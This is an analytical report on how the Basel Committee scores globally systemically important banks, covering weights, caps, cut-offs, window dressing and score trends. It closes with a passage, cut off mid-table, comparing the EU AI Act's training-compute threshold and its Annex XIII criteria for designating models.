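| JPMorgan Chase | 3,570 | 525 | 505 | 4 | 4 |
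| Citigroup | 2,895 | 426 | 427 | 3 | 3 |
| Bank of America | 2,696 | 396 | 306 | 3 | 2 |
| Wells Fargo | 1,961 | 288 | 172 | 2 | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1,518 | 223 | 248 | 1 | 2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 1,283 | 189 | 260 | 1 | 2 |
| U.S. Bancorp | 525 | 77 | 35 | None | None |
| PNC | 425 | 62 | 30 | None | None |
| BNY Mellon | 410 | 60 | 150 | None | 1 |
| State Street | 345 | 51 | 148 | None | 1 |
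| Capital One | 336 | 49 | 19 | None | None |

The line puts six of the eight G-SIBs in the wrong bucket. Wells Fargo, mostly an ordinary lender, would need more extra capital than under the formula, and Morgan Stanley, with its large trading business, would need less. BNY Mellon and State Street would need no extra capital. Fitting a new line to the 2013 figures alone gives the same buckets.

### How a 91% fit can misplace so many banks

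R² compares a line's errors with the spread of the scores:

*R² = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the scores)*

Among the OFR's 34 banks, scores run from 3 for Zions to 464 for JPMorgan, with a standard deviation of 126 points. The errors of the best-fit line have a standard deviation of 39 points, so the R² is 1 − (39 ÷ 126)², or 90%. If the errors were just as large but the scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, the R² would be 39%.

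The six largest banks account for 83% of the variation in size and 78% of the variation in scores. Any line that runs from the cluster of small banks up to those six will have a high R², because it gets the easy comparisons between giant and small banks right.

Supervisors need the formula most for banks near the cut-off, where an error of 39 points can easily change whether a bank is classed as a G-SIB. Eight US banks had size scores between 30 and 65 at the end of 2015. The correlation between size and the G-SIB score among them was -0.07, so size was almost no help in predicting which banks had higher scores. The two G-SIBs in the group, BNY Mellon and State Street, ranked fourth and seventh by size.

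The pattern is similar worldwide. Of the six G-SIBs with the lowest scores at the end of 2014, BNY Mellon and State Street scored highest but were the smallest. Sumitomo Mitsui, the largest of the six, was more than five times the size of State Street but scored slightly lower.

Much of the mismatch between size and score comes from a few unusual banks. Size accounts for 40% of the variation in scores among the 26 US banks that were not G-SIBs, and 74% if Northern Trust is left out. It ranks ordinary commercial banks fairly well but custody banks very badly. A supervisor could replace the five categories with size and a separate rule for custody banks, but that would not correct the errors for Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley.

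### Is the extra information worth having?

The OFR points to Northern Trust's higher score, but that shows only that the score and size rank banks differently, not that the score is right. Someone who believes size is the better guide could say the formula overrates custody. The Basel Committee itself thought substitutability had too much influence on the score, and Haubrich and DeKoning say that without the cap, a few banks would score higher than most regulators would think reasonable.

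An outside measure would help to settle this. The OFR's contagion index estimates how much loss would spread to the rest of the financial system if a bank defaulted:

*contagion index = connectivity × net worth × (outside leverage − 1)*

Connectivity is the share of a bank's liabilities that other financial institutions hold. Outside leverage is the bank's claims on borrowers outside the financial system, divided by its net worth. In the OFR's ranking of 27 US banks on this index, BNY Mellon is 6th. State Street is 8th, ahead of three larger banks: U.S. Bancorp (12th), PNC (15th) and Capital One (23rd). Northern Trust is 17th, also ahead of Capital One.

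The index supports the score's ordering of these banks, but it is not fully independent evidence, because liabilities to other financial institutions raise both the index and the score. However, the index doesn't measure custody or payments, so the custody banks' high ranking on it doesn't depend on the category that critics distrust most.

The same table also ranks banks by the government support they received in 2007-09, which reverses the order. PNC was 8th, U.S. Bancorp 9th and Capital One 11th, while BNY Mellon was 16th and State Street 20th. This is weak evidence against the score, because a larger or weaker bank needs more money to survive whether or not its failure would do more damage. The 1985 computer failure at the Bank of New York suggests that the danger a custody bank poses may depend little on how much capital it needs. CoVaR also ranks PNC and Capital One above State Street,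 but the OFR doubts that market-based measures can detect a lack of substitutes.

Busch and colleagues provide a way to measure how much the other categories add for banks in general. They removed the part of each indicator that size could predict, then used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to group what was left. Three factors emerged:

- underwriting and derivatives;
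- claims and liabilities abroad;
- payments and custody.

Together, size and these factors account for 98% of the variation in G-SIB scores. The factors contain only what size can't predict, so their contribution is roughly the 98% minus the 76% that size accounts for alone, or 22 percentage points. With the three Chinese banks included, it is about a third of the variation. (The same method produces a weight of 67% for size in a simplified formula, which is a different quantity.)

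The factors include none of the three interconnectedness indicators, even though interconnectedness has the highest correlation with the score of any category. It overlaps so much with size that it adds little once size is known. Substitutability has the lowest correlation with the score but shares only about a third of its variation with size, so it has much more to add. The exclusion of interconnectedness depends partly on the threshold Busch and colleagues used. They kept an indicator only if its correlation with a factor was at least 0.7, and one interconnectedness indicator, claims on other financial institutions, reached 0.60. An earlier study by Passmore and von Hafften kept that indicator as a fourth factor.

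The factors also help to predict plain ΔCoVaR. Size alone explains about 1% of its variation, while size and the three factors together explain 15%. All three factors are statistically significantly related to ΔCoVaR. Business abroad has the strongest relationship, perhaps partly because of the world share index. This is evidence that the other categories contain information about systemic risk that size does not, but most of the variation in ΔCoVaR remains unexplained.

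## Would different weights change which banks are designated?

Different weights would change only a few names on the G-SIB list. Researchers have reweighted the Basel indicators to even out the categories' influence and to match market-based measures, and the resulting lists share about 90% or more of their banks with the official list. Weights can matter more for how much extra capital a particular bank must hold, and for custody banks, which get most of their points from one category.

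### Equal weights, unequal influence

The Basel Committee gives each of the five categories a weight of 20%, but a category affects the ranking only if banks score differently in it. If every bank had the same size score, the ranking would depend entirely on the other four categories.

Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016), in *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, argue that the official score is biased because the categories that vary most across banks dominate it. They illustrate this with 75 invented banks and five unrelated categories. The categories all have the same average, but the most variable has five times the standard deviation of the least variable. Across 1,000 simulations, the more variable a category was, the more closely the ranking by overall score matched the ranking by that category.

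One way to measure a category's influence is its contribution to the variance of the score:

*variance contribution = weight × covariance of the category with the score ÷ variance of the score*

The five categories' contributions add up to 100%. In the simulation, where the categories are unrelated, the most variable category contributes about 45% and the least variable about 2%, although each has a weight of 20%.

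For real banks, the imbalance is much smaller. Benoit and colleagues publish the standard deviations and correlations of the categories for 106 banks at the end of 2014, which are enough to calculate each category's contribution. Complexity, for example, has a covariance of about 14,600 with the score, whose variance is about 11,200, so it contributes 0.2 × 14,600 ÷ 11,200, or 26%.

| Category | Standard deviation, basis points | Contribution to the score's variance | Equivalent weight after standardizing |
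|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 17% | 25% |
| Interconnectedness | 96 | 17% | 26% |
| Substitutability | 124 (183 without the cap) | 19% | 14% |
| Complexity | 152 | 26% | 17% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 135 | 21% | 19% |

Size has slightly less influence on scores than its weight suggests, and complexity has more. If substitutability's correlations with the other categories stayed the same, it would contribute about a quarter of the variance in scores without the cap, roughly as much as complexity.

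### Evening out the influence

As a remedy, Benoit and colleagues propose dividing each category by its standard deviation before averaging, which in effect changes the weights. Complexity varies about 1.5 times as much as size, so standardizing has the same effect on the ranking as giving complexity two-thirds of size's weight. The last column of the table shows the equivalent weights when substitutability has no cap.

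In the data for the end of 2014, the 30 banks with the highest standardized scores were exactly the 30 official G-SIBs, but four of them would have changed buckets. Bank of America would have needed €5.2 billion more capital and ICBC €8.4 billion more, while HSBC would have needed €5.0 billion less and Morgan Stanley €1.9 billion less. All four had official scores within 11 points of a bucket boundary. The changes also depend on the new boundaries, which Benoit and colleagues placed at large gaps between banks' scores because the official ones don't apply to standardized scores.

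With the previous year's data, the list itself would have changed slightly, adding China Construction Bank and dropping State Street and Standard Chartered. In *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring*, a later article covering 119 banks, Benoit, Hurlin and Perignon (2019) again concluded that the official method severely distorts how much capital each bank must hold.

"Distorts" is a strong word, because equal weighting can mean two things. Under the official formula without the cap, a 1% share of the world's business counts the same in every category. After standardizing, a 1% share in the substitutability category counts only 55% as much as a 1% share in size, because a few banks dominate custody and payments, which makes the category more variable. But that dominance is also why those banks would be hard to replace, so there is a good argument for letting it raise their scores. The Committee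 instead limited this effect by capping the category.

Standardizing doesn't make the contributions exactly equal either, because a category that moves closely with the others still contributes more. With the 2014 figures and the cap, contributions would range from 18% for substitutability to 22% for interconnectedness. *Smart systemic-risk scores* (Benoit, 2024) uses a method from portfolio management that adjusts the weights until every component contributes the same amount. For the five categories in 2014, with the cap applied, this would require weights of about 23% for size, 22% for interconnectedness, 21% for substitutability, 18% for cross-jurisdictional activity and 15% for complexity. None of these is far from 20%. Benoit proposes the method as an alternative to the cap, and without the cap substitutability would need a lower weight.

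### What the cap changes

The cap on substitutability has had a larger effect than one might expect from its wording, but on very few banks. Jiron and colleagues calculated scores for the end of 2018 with and without the cap. Without it, each point above 500 in the category would add a fifth of a point to the overall score, so the gap between the two scores shows roughly how far above the cap each bank was.

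| Bank | Score with cap | Score without cap | Substitutability score without cap | Bucket with cap | Bucket without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 437 | 565 | 1,140 | 4 | 5 |
| Citigroup | 382 | 426 | 720 | 3 | 3 |
| BNY Mellon | 152 | 205 | 765 | 1 | 1 |
| State Street | 140 | 157 | 585 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the cap changes no other bank's score, because the Committee divides by the sample totals before it applies the cap. All four banks are G-SIBs with or without the cap, so it did not affect the list. Without it, JPMorgan's surcharge would have been 3.5% instead of 2.5%.

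Benoit and colleagues calculate that at the end of 2014 the substitutability cap lowered JPMorgan's capital requirement by about €12 billion and Citigroup's by about €5 billion, together 6.6% of all the extra capital required of G-SIBs. A year earlier the total reduction was €25.6 billion, most of it for JPMorgan, whose uncapped score of 646 would have put it in a sixth bucket. Risk.net's *Substitutability cap keeps JP Morgan out of top G-Sib bucket* also reports that JPMorgan benefited from the cap more than any other G-SIB.

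The main objection to the cap is that it removes the incentive to shrink. At the end of 2018, BNY Mellon could have given up about a third of its business in the capped category without lowering its score, and JPMorgan more than half. Either bank could also have expanded in custody or payments without having to hold more capital. Benoit and colleagues add that once supervisors agree to cap one category, banks with high scores in other categories have a reason to lobby for caps there too.

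The Clearing House, a banking trade group with an interest in the outcome, has defended the cap. Its note *Rationale for Keeping the Cap on the Substitutability Category* (Covas, 2017) bases the case on a market-based measure of systemic risk and US banks' regulatory filings. Market-based measures are a weak test of this category in particular, since the Office of Financial Research doubts that they can detect a lack of substitutes.

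Supervisors could lift the cap without raising JPMorgan's surcharge much. Jiron and colleagues replaced the buckets with a smooth curve and chose its slope so that surcharges based on uncapped scores stayed close to the current ones. JPMorgan's surcharge would rise from 2.5% to 2.58% and BNY Mellon's from 1% to 1.11%. Both banks would then need somewhat less capital if they shrank their custody business.

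### Letting market data choose the weights

Standardizing equalizes the categories' influence, but it gives no reason to think they deserve equal influence. Passmore and von Hafften (2017), in *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, tried to estimate how much each indicator should count. Their method, which Busch and colleagues later followed in their own factor analysis, has four steps:

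1. Remove from each of the other eleven indicators the part that size predicts.
2. Group what is left into a few factors, and drop the indicators that are only loosely linked to them.
3. Regress a measure of the damage from a bank's failure on total exposures and the factors.
4. Turn the coefficients into percentages, and divide each factor's percentage among the indicators in it.

Passmore and von Hafften used SRISK to measure damage. According to Busch and colleagues, the resulting weights were highest for total exposures and business abroad, zero for market activities, and slightly negative for payments and custody. Passmore and von Hafften attribute the negative weights to investors seeing payments and custody as steadier than other business in a downturn, after accounting for size.

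That may be true, but it concerns how likely the bank is to run short of capital, not how much harm its failure would do. A negative weight would let a bank lower its score by taking on more custody business. The high weight on size is also unsurprising, since SRISK depends mostly on a bank's liabilities. The journal version of the paper, published under the same title (Passmore and von Hafften, 2019), does not include the reweighting.

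Busch and colleagues repeated the exercise with ΔCoVaR. The coefficients were 0.066 for size, 0.107 for business abroad, 0.050 for underwriting and derivatives, and 0.025 for payments and custody. These add up to about 0.248, so business abroad gets a weight of 0.107 ÷ 0.248, or 43%. They also ran the method with the official G-SIB score as the target.

| Indicators | Official weight | Target: ΔCoVaR | Target: G-SIB score |
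|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20% | 27% | 67% |
| Claims and liabilities abroad | 20% | 43% | 14% |
| Underwriting and derivatives | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| Payments and custody | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| The other five indicators | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| **Share of variation explained** | | **0.15** | **0.98** |

The official weights in the table are those in force before the Committee added trading volume.

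The ΔCoVaR weights are based on a weak relationship, and the weight on size is especially uncertain. The coefficient on size has a standard error of about 0.036, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.136. If the other coefficients stay the same, the weight on size could be from zero to 43%. The true range is probably wider, because the regression counts the same banks in several years.

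Including three more banks moves the estimate across much of that range. When Busch and colleagues included ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China, the coefficient on size became slightly negative and statistically insignificant, and they gave size a weight of zero. The weight on business abroad rose to 54%. That weight may partly reflect the use of a world share index.

### What the 67% means

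The version that uses the G-SIB score as its target is a useful check on the method because the correct weights are known. The method gives size a weight of 67%, compared with 20% in the official formula.

The first step accounts for most of the difference. It removes size from all the other indicators, so anything they have in common with size counts towards the weight on size. Size also stands in for the five indicators that the second step drops, which have a third of the official weight. The 67% therefore mostly measures how well size predicts the rest of the score, and supervisors should not compare it with the official 20%.

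In the appendix, Busch and colleagues give a formula that would correct for part of this by subtracting the size already present in the other indicators. The published percentages don't seem to include that subtraction. They match the simple calculation above, which divides each coefficient by the total.

The same problem affects the 27% weight on size in the ΔCoVaR version, which is higher than the official weight. Without the three Chinese banks, business abroad has a correlation of 0.34 with ΔCoVaR and 0.66 with size. Even if size had no relationship of its own with ΔCoVaR, the two should therefore have a correlation of about 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.22. The actual correlation is only 0.12, so among banks with the same amount of business abroad, the larger ones tend to have a slightly lower ΔCoVaR. A supervisor who took ΔCoVaR seriously would have a case for giving more weight to business abroad,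 but not to size.

### Why the list barely moves

The ΔCoVaR weights put more than twice as much weight on business abroad as the official ones do, and none on interconnectedness. Yet when Busch and colleagues recalculated the scores with them, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the official one. On average, 89% of the official G-SIBs would have stayed on the list, so about three banks a year would have lost their places. Very few banks changed buckets. Passmore and von Hafften also found only limited changes in buckets with their SRISK weights.

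The reason is collinearity. Because banks that rank high in one category usually rank high in the others, moving weight between categories mostly replaces one high number with another. A simplified case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose all five categories have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of *r*. If the new weights add up to 1, the correlation between the new score and an equally weighted one is

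*√[(r + (1 − r) ÷ 5) ÷ (r + (1 − r) × sum of the squared new weights)]*

When the ΔCoVaR weights are grouped by category, their squares add up to about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for equal weights. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores, using the actual average correlation of 0.69 between categories. It would give 0.81 if the categories were uncorrelated. Busch and colleagues found a rank correlation a little below 0.98, as one would expect, since real categories differ in spread and the new weights also drop some indicators within them.

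The list is also stable because few banks score close to the cut-off. At the end of 2014, the only bank within 20 points below it was Royal Bank of Canada, with a score of 123.

But the weights can matter a lot for a bank with an unusual mix of business. The table below applies the different weights to the indicator scores of JPMorgan and BNY Mellon at the end of 2015. Only the first row includes the cap.

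| Weights | JPMorgan | BNY Mellon |
|---|---|---|
| Official, with cap | 464 | 160 |
| Official, without cap | 582 | 227 |
| Estimated from ΔCoVaR | 523 | 178 |
| Estimated from the G-SIB score (67% on size) | 479 | 114 |

JPMorgan's score varies by more than 100 points across the rows, but it is a G-SIB in all of them, and only the second row would change its surcharge. BNY Mellon has a much lower score, and putting 67% of the weight on size would take it off the list. The high correlations hide cases like this because they are calculated across all the banks in the sample, most of which have a more ordinary mix of business.

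### The cut-off matters at least as much

Changing the cut-off can remove as many banks as changing the weights. Jiron and colleagues derived a cut-off from the data instead of relying on the Committee's judgment. For each indicator, they used a clustering algorithm to find the main group of banks with similar market shares, and took the largest bank in that group as the borderline case. They then combined the borderline shares using the official weights to get a cut-off of 152, which they rounded to 150.

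The higher cut-off would have removed UniCredit, Standard Chartered and Toronto-Dominion from the list of 29 banks at the end of 2018. State Street would have stayed only because Jiron and colleagues also lifted the cap on substitutability, which raised its score from 140 to 157.

Passmore and von Hafften moved the cut-off in the other direction. They assumed that the G-SIB score is right on average but can be off for individual banks, and estimated the size of those errors from market data. They then lowered the cut-off from 130 to 52, where they were 95% confident that no true G-SIB was below it. Banks between the two cut-offs, which now have no surcharge, would need one of at least 2.25%.

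Their estimates of how often banks fail had an even larger effect on capital. Using bank losses from 2008 to 2013, they concluded that a bank in bucket 4 needs a surcharge of 7.75%, or 13.25% if it relies heavily on short-term funding, compared with the official 2.5%.

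## When a bank's score falls, does its systemic risk fall?

A bank's G-SIB score can fall even if the bank's failure would do as much harm as before. A score can fall because the bank cuts back, other banks grow faster, exchange rates move, or the bank trims its balance sheet just before the reporting date. Between 2013 and 2022 the average G-SIB's score fell slightly, and growth at other banks seems to have contributed more to the fall than cuts at the G-SIBs.

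### What fell between 2013 and 2022

*G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), a Basel Committee working paper, tracks scores over the first ten years of the current method. The average G-SIB score fell 12 points (5%), while the average for the other banks in the sample rose 1.5 points (2.6%).

Complexity accounts for 8.5 of the 12 points, interconnectedness for 1.8, and size for 0.1. Among the other banks, complexity added 4.1 points, and the remaining categories together offset more than half of that.

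The complexity category has three indicators, and the G-SIBs reported smaller amounts for all of them in 2022 than in 2013:

| Indicator | Change at G-SIBs | Change at other banks | G-SIBs' share of the total, 2013 | G-SIBs' share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives | -10.5% | +30% | 88% | 82% |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | -11% | +79% | 77% | 63% |
| Level 3 assets | -2% | +56% | 72% | 62% |

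These cuts are in euros, not adjusted for inflation, so they look like a real reduction. But if the G-SIBs had made the same cuts and the other banks had not changed, the G-SIBs' average share of the three complexity indicators would have dropped only from 79% to 77.7%. It actually dropped to 69%. By this calculation, the G-SIBs' own cuts account for only about an eighth of the fall in their complexity scores, and growth at other banks accounts for the rest.

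Some of the change comes from how banks and assets are classified, not from what banks do. Libertucci and colleagues count a bank as a G-SIB only in the years when it was on the list, so when a bank leaves the list, its derivatives are counted in the non-G-SIB group. They also warn that banks may have moved some Level 3 assets into Level 2, the category for assets whose value is easier to observe, as prices became more transparent.

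The pattern also holds for a fixed group of 61 banks. Scores fell at 18 of the 27 that were G-SIBs in 2013 and rose at 24 of the 34 that weren't. A regression on these banks shows that scores converged, with a bank that started at twice another's score ending, on average, at about 1.6 times the other's score. Across the whole sample, though, the proportional spread of scores hardly changed (the variance of log scores went from 0.46 to 0.45), perhaps because new banks kept joining.

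The fall at the top may not have lasted. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025) reports that Bank of America and ICBC moved up to bucket 3 in 2025, and BNP Paribas followed in 2026.

### Lower scores at larger banks

Because each indicator is a share of the sample total, a bank's score falls whenever the bank grows more slowly than the sample. The sample's total exposures rose by about 55% between 2013 and 2022. If a bank's exposures rose by 40% over that period, its size score would have fallen by about 10% (1.40 ÷ 1.55 = 0.90).

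Libertucci and colleagues recalculated the scores with the sample totals and exchange rates fixed at their 2013 values, to see how the banks' own amounts had changed. The average G-SIB's recalculated score fell at first, levelled off in 2015-16, and then rose by more than it had fallen. The G-SIBs were doing more business in 2022 than in 2013, even though their official scores were lower.

The fixed version may not be the better guide to harm. Some allowance for growth makes sense, because a loss of €100 billion does less damage to a larger economy. Libertucci and colleagues also let the 2013 totals grow in line with world GDP, with global banking assets, or with the combined assets of banks and other financial firms. The average G-SIB's score fell in all three versions. The G-SIBs grew, but more slowly than the world economy and the financial system.

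The sample also limits the official score, because it includes few banks beyond the 75 largest. Among all banks with exposures above €200 billion, those too small for the sample raised their share of Level 3 assets from 2% to 14%, and their share of trading and available-for-sale securities from 3% to 12%. Inflation explains part of this increase, since the €200 billion threshold is fixed and the number of banks above it rose from 86 to 107. But the increase still suggests that the G-SIBs' share of complex business fell by more than their scores show.

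If risky business moves from a G-SIB to several smaller banks, the G-SIB's failure would probably do less harm, so its score should fall. But the risk to the whole system may not fall, especially if the smaller banks would all lose money at the same time.

### How exchange rates move scores

Banks report in their own currencies, and supervisors convert the amounts to euros. A stronger dollar therefore raises US banks' scores and lowers other banks' scores, even if no bank does anything different.

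Suppose 30% of the sample's business is in dollars and the dollar rises by 10% against all other currencies. The sample totals grow by 3%. A bank that does all its business in dollars now has 1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.068 times its old share, so a score of 220 becomes 235. A bank with no dollar business has 1 ÷ 1.03 = 0.971 times its old share, so a score of 235 becomes 228. The boundary between the first two buckets is at 230, so the first bank's surcharge rises from 1% to 1.5% and the second bank's falls from 1.5% to 1%.

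Exchange rates can change the sample totals substantially within a single year. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021, the totals grew by an average of 14.9%, and exchange rates accounted for 5.6 percentage points of that. The revised scoring rules, which took effect that year, also raised most of the totals, partly because several indicators now include banks' insurance subsidiaries.

Over the full ten years, exchange rates matter less. Europe's average share of the indicators fell from 47% to 35%, while the share of banks outside Europe and the Americas rose from 20% to 32%. Libertucci and colleagues found much the same regional pattern with exchange rates fixed. A European bank's score may therefore have fallen mainly because Chinese banks grew quickly.

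The Federal Reserve's own scoring method avoids yearly currency swings because its coefficients are fixed. They use exchange rates from 2011-13, according to *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*.

### Did the surcharge change what banks do?

Even a real cut may not be a result of the G-SIB rules. After the crisis, many large banks had to reduce their debts anyway, and low interest rates and other new regulations changed which businesses were profitable. Researchers try to isolate the effect of the rules by comparing G-SIBs with other banks before and after the rules began, a method called difference-in-differences.

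Libertucci and colleagues used confidential data on 126 banks in 22 countries to compare 2010-12, before the current scoring method, with 2013-17 and 2018-22. Their regressions control for fixed differences between banks and for anything that affected all the banks in a country in a given year. The table shows how much more each ratio changed at G-SIBs than at other banks.

| Ratio to total exposures | 2013-17 compared with 2010-12 | 2018-22 compared with 2010-12 |
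|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives (face value) | -1.6 times exposures (not significant) | -3.3 times exposures |
| Level 3 assets | -1.1 percentage points | -1.3 percentage points |
| Securities | -3.6 points | -7.0 points |
| Liquid securities | +2.3 points | +3.6 points |
| Claims outside the home country | +5.2 points | +5.8 points |

The first four rows fit the incentives. Banks can lower their scores by holding fewer derivatives, Level 3 assets and trading securities, and the formula lets them deduct liquid securities from the trading total. Claims abroad don't fit, because they jumped in 2021, by 25.4% at G-SIBs and 9.7% at other banks. The Committee also widened the definition that year, but Libertucci and colleagues got similar results without the new definition.

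These are all ratios to total exposures, so a G-SIB can lower them by growing. The same study finds no sign that G-SIBs held back their growth. Its estimate implies that, relative to other banks, they were about 45% larger in 2018-22 than in 2010-12. That seems too high, because the group totals show a gap of only several per cent over most of the period. But if G-SIBs did grow faster, their ratio of securities to exposures could have fallen even if the amount of securities they held didn't change.

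An earlier study, *Playing it safe* (Goel and Mathur, 2019), reached the opposite conclusion about size. It found that G-SIBs had been growing more slowly than other banks since the crisis and that the gap widened after 2012. Its data end in 2017 and cover a different set of banks. It also found that G-SIBs cut back on securities and on unsecured borrowing from other banks, but did not reduce lending more than their peers did.

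Goel and Mathur's comparison of US and European banks gives better evidence that banks respond to the rules. Unlike the European rules, the second US scoring method counts short-term wholesale funding. After 2012, US G-SIBs reduced their reliance on this funding by about 7 percentage points more than European G-SIBs did. Many other changes in banking affected both groups, so the US rule probably caused some of the difference. However, reducing this funding mainly makes a bank less likely to suffer a run, and the Basel score doesn't count wholesale funding.

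Libertucci and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Goel and others that held sample totals and exchange rates fixed, which rules out the two effects above. Less profitable G-SIBs reduced their scores relative to equally profitable banks that faced no surcharge, but more profitable G-SIBs did not. This makes sense if only the stronger banks find the extra capital worth its cost. It also means a higher surcharge could leave more of the business with the most profitable G-SIBs.

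### Trimming the balance sheet in December

The score mostly uses figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days and growing again in January. Supervisors call this window dressing. Busch and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Behn and others showing that G-SIBs tend to reduce their activities around year-end, which affects their capital requirements. A 2024 study by Naylor and others, which Libertucci and colleagues describe, found that total derivatives and repos (short-term loans backed by securities) drop significantly at year-end.

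Attempts to lower scores explain only part of the drop. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's research attributed around half of the year-end contractions it measured to window dressing by G-SIBs, most notably in derivatives.

How much a bank lowers its score by cutting derivatives depends on what the other banks do. The table shows the effect of a 10% cut in December on a bank with 8% of the sample's derivatives, which has an indicator score of 800. The calculation uses the G-SIBs' 82% share of all derivatives and the indicator's weight of one-fifteenth.

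| Who cuts derivatives by 10% | Bank's derivatives score | Change in its G-SIB score |
|---|---|---|
| Only this bank | 726 | -4.9 |
| Every G-SIB | 784 | -1.0 |
| Every bank in the sample | 800 | 0 |

Most of the benefit disappears if all the G-SIBs do the same thing, although a bank that doesn't would see its score rise. Even 4.9 points matters only to a bank close to a bucket boundary, but a bank can trim several indicators at once.

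Window dressing also distorts trends in scores less than their levels. If G-SIBs cut their derivatives by the same proportion every December, their scores are too low every year, but the change from 2013 to 2022 is about right. The 12-point fall would be misleading only if G-SIBs made larger cuts in 2022 than in 2013, relative to other banks. Libertucci and colleagues leave that possibility open and suggest repeating their analysis with more frequent data.

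### Replacing year-end figures with averages

The obvious remedy is to average each indicator over the year. The Basel Committee asked banks for their views on averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily values, and preferred daily values, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. On 16 October 2026, the Committee published final amendments on window dressing and opened a consultation on the wider G-SIB method, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026).

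US regulators have proposed a similar change but have not yet finalized it. The Federal Reserve (2023) proposed using averages of daily or monthly values for certain indicators that banks now report for a single date. It proposed averaging again in March 2026 and took comments until 18 June.

Banks object mainly to daily averages for derivatives. In their letter *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, SIFMA and other financial trade groups ask for monthly values instead. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset one another, a process called compression, and the face value of their derivatives builds up between rounds. The groups argue that daily figures would count these temporary build-ups and overstate the total. Offsetting contracts do add more to face value than to potential losses. But the build-ups are there for much of the year, and a figure taken just after each round would miss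 them.

The trade groups also want quarter-end averages for business abroad. A bank could still trim its balance sheet under that system, but it would have to do so four times a year. Daily averages would be much harder to manipulate.

The change will also make scores harder to compare over time. When supervisors first use averages, banks that trimmed the most in December will see their scores rise relative to other banks', even if they do the same business as the year before.

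### What share prices and default risk did

Market-based measures don't depend on the sample totals or on December balance sheets, so they offer a separate check. In Busch and colleagues' data, the gap in average ΔCoVaR between G-SIBs and other banks began to narrow in 2011, the year of the first G-SIB list.

A successful reform would narrow the gap in ΔCoVaR between G-SIBs and other banks, but the gap could also have narrowed without any special improvement at G-SIBs. Average ΔCoVaR was falling for all banks as the crisis receded, and a proportional fall shrinks the gap. For example, if ΔCoVaR is 2.0% for G-SIBs and 1.5% for other banks, halving both reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points. Busch and colleagues accept that other factors could explain the convergence. They also cite research finding that market-based measures rank firms well at a given moment but that changes in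 them over time contain little information.

Libertucci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Furukawa and others, which used ΔCoVaR and SRISK and concluded that the reforms had lowered G-SIBs' contribution to systemic risk more than other banks'. Goel and Mathur report that SRISK for G-SIBs fell by roughly 17% between 2013 and 2017. But a bank can reduce its SRISK just by raising capital, so the drop may mean that G-SIBs had become safer but their failure would still do as much damage as before.

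The evidence that G-SIBs became safer is fairly strong. Goel and Mathur used quarterly data from 2005 to 2018 to estimate the chance of distress within a year for about 500 large banks. They defined distress as a 50% fall in the share price or a downgrade below investment grade, and predicted it from capital, asset quality, costs, liquidity and signs of overheating in credit markets. The G-SIBs' estimated risk fell below its pre-crisis level and was lower than other banks'. Higher capital and more stable funding explain most of the improvement, while weak profits limited it.

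They had good reason to use a model instead of relying on credit default swaps alone. Swap prices were near record lows just before the 2007-09 crisis, even though banks were far from safe. After the crisis, prices stayed above their earlier levels, partly because investors had become less confident that governments would rescue banks. That raises the cost of insuring a bank's debt even if the bank is no riskier.

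The score is meant to exclude a bank's chance of failure, so a lower chance of failure doesn't confirm that the fall in scores was right. ΔCoVaR is closer to what the score is meant to measure, but these comparisons use averages for groups of banks. A more direct test would check whether the banks whose scores fell most also had the largest falls in ΔCoVaR. It would need many years of data because a single bank's ΔCoVaR changes so much from year to year.

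## Do the indicators proposed for AI models move with training compute?

No regulator scores AI models the way the Basel Committee scores banks. The closest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT) that pose "systemic risk". The Act uses one number, training compute, to identify these models, and lists other criteria that the European Commission must consider in its own designations.

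If the other criteria all rose and fell with training compute, a score that combined them would mostly measure compute. Three of the criteria are arithmetically related. Benchmark scores have followed compute fairly closely, but the link is weakening. A model's number of users probably depends much less on compute, and the same may be true of its tendency to guess.

### The EU threshold and the Annex XIII criteria

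Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Above 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion), the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

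The threshold is still 10^25 in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which is current to 27 July 2026. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when changes in technology make it necessary, and EU lawmakers have amended other parts of the Act. The Commission planned to start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Erben and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

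The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. To do so, it must consider the seven criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act:

| Criterion | Link to training compute |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) | Arithmetic |
| Quality or size of the training data | Arithmetic for size, none for quality |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Compute itself, or close to it |
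| Modalities (whether the model handles text, images and so on) | No direct link |
| Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Statistical, and weakening |
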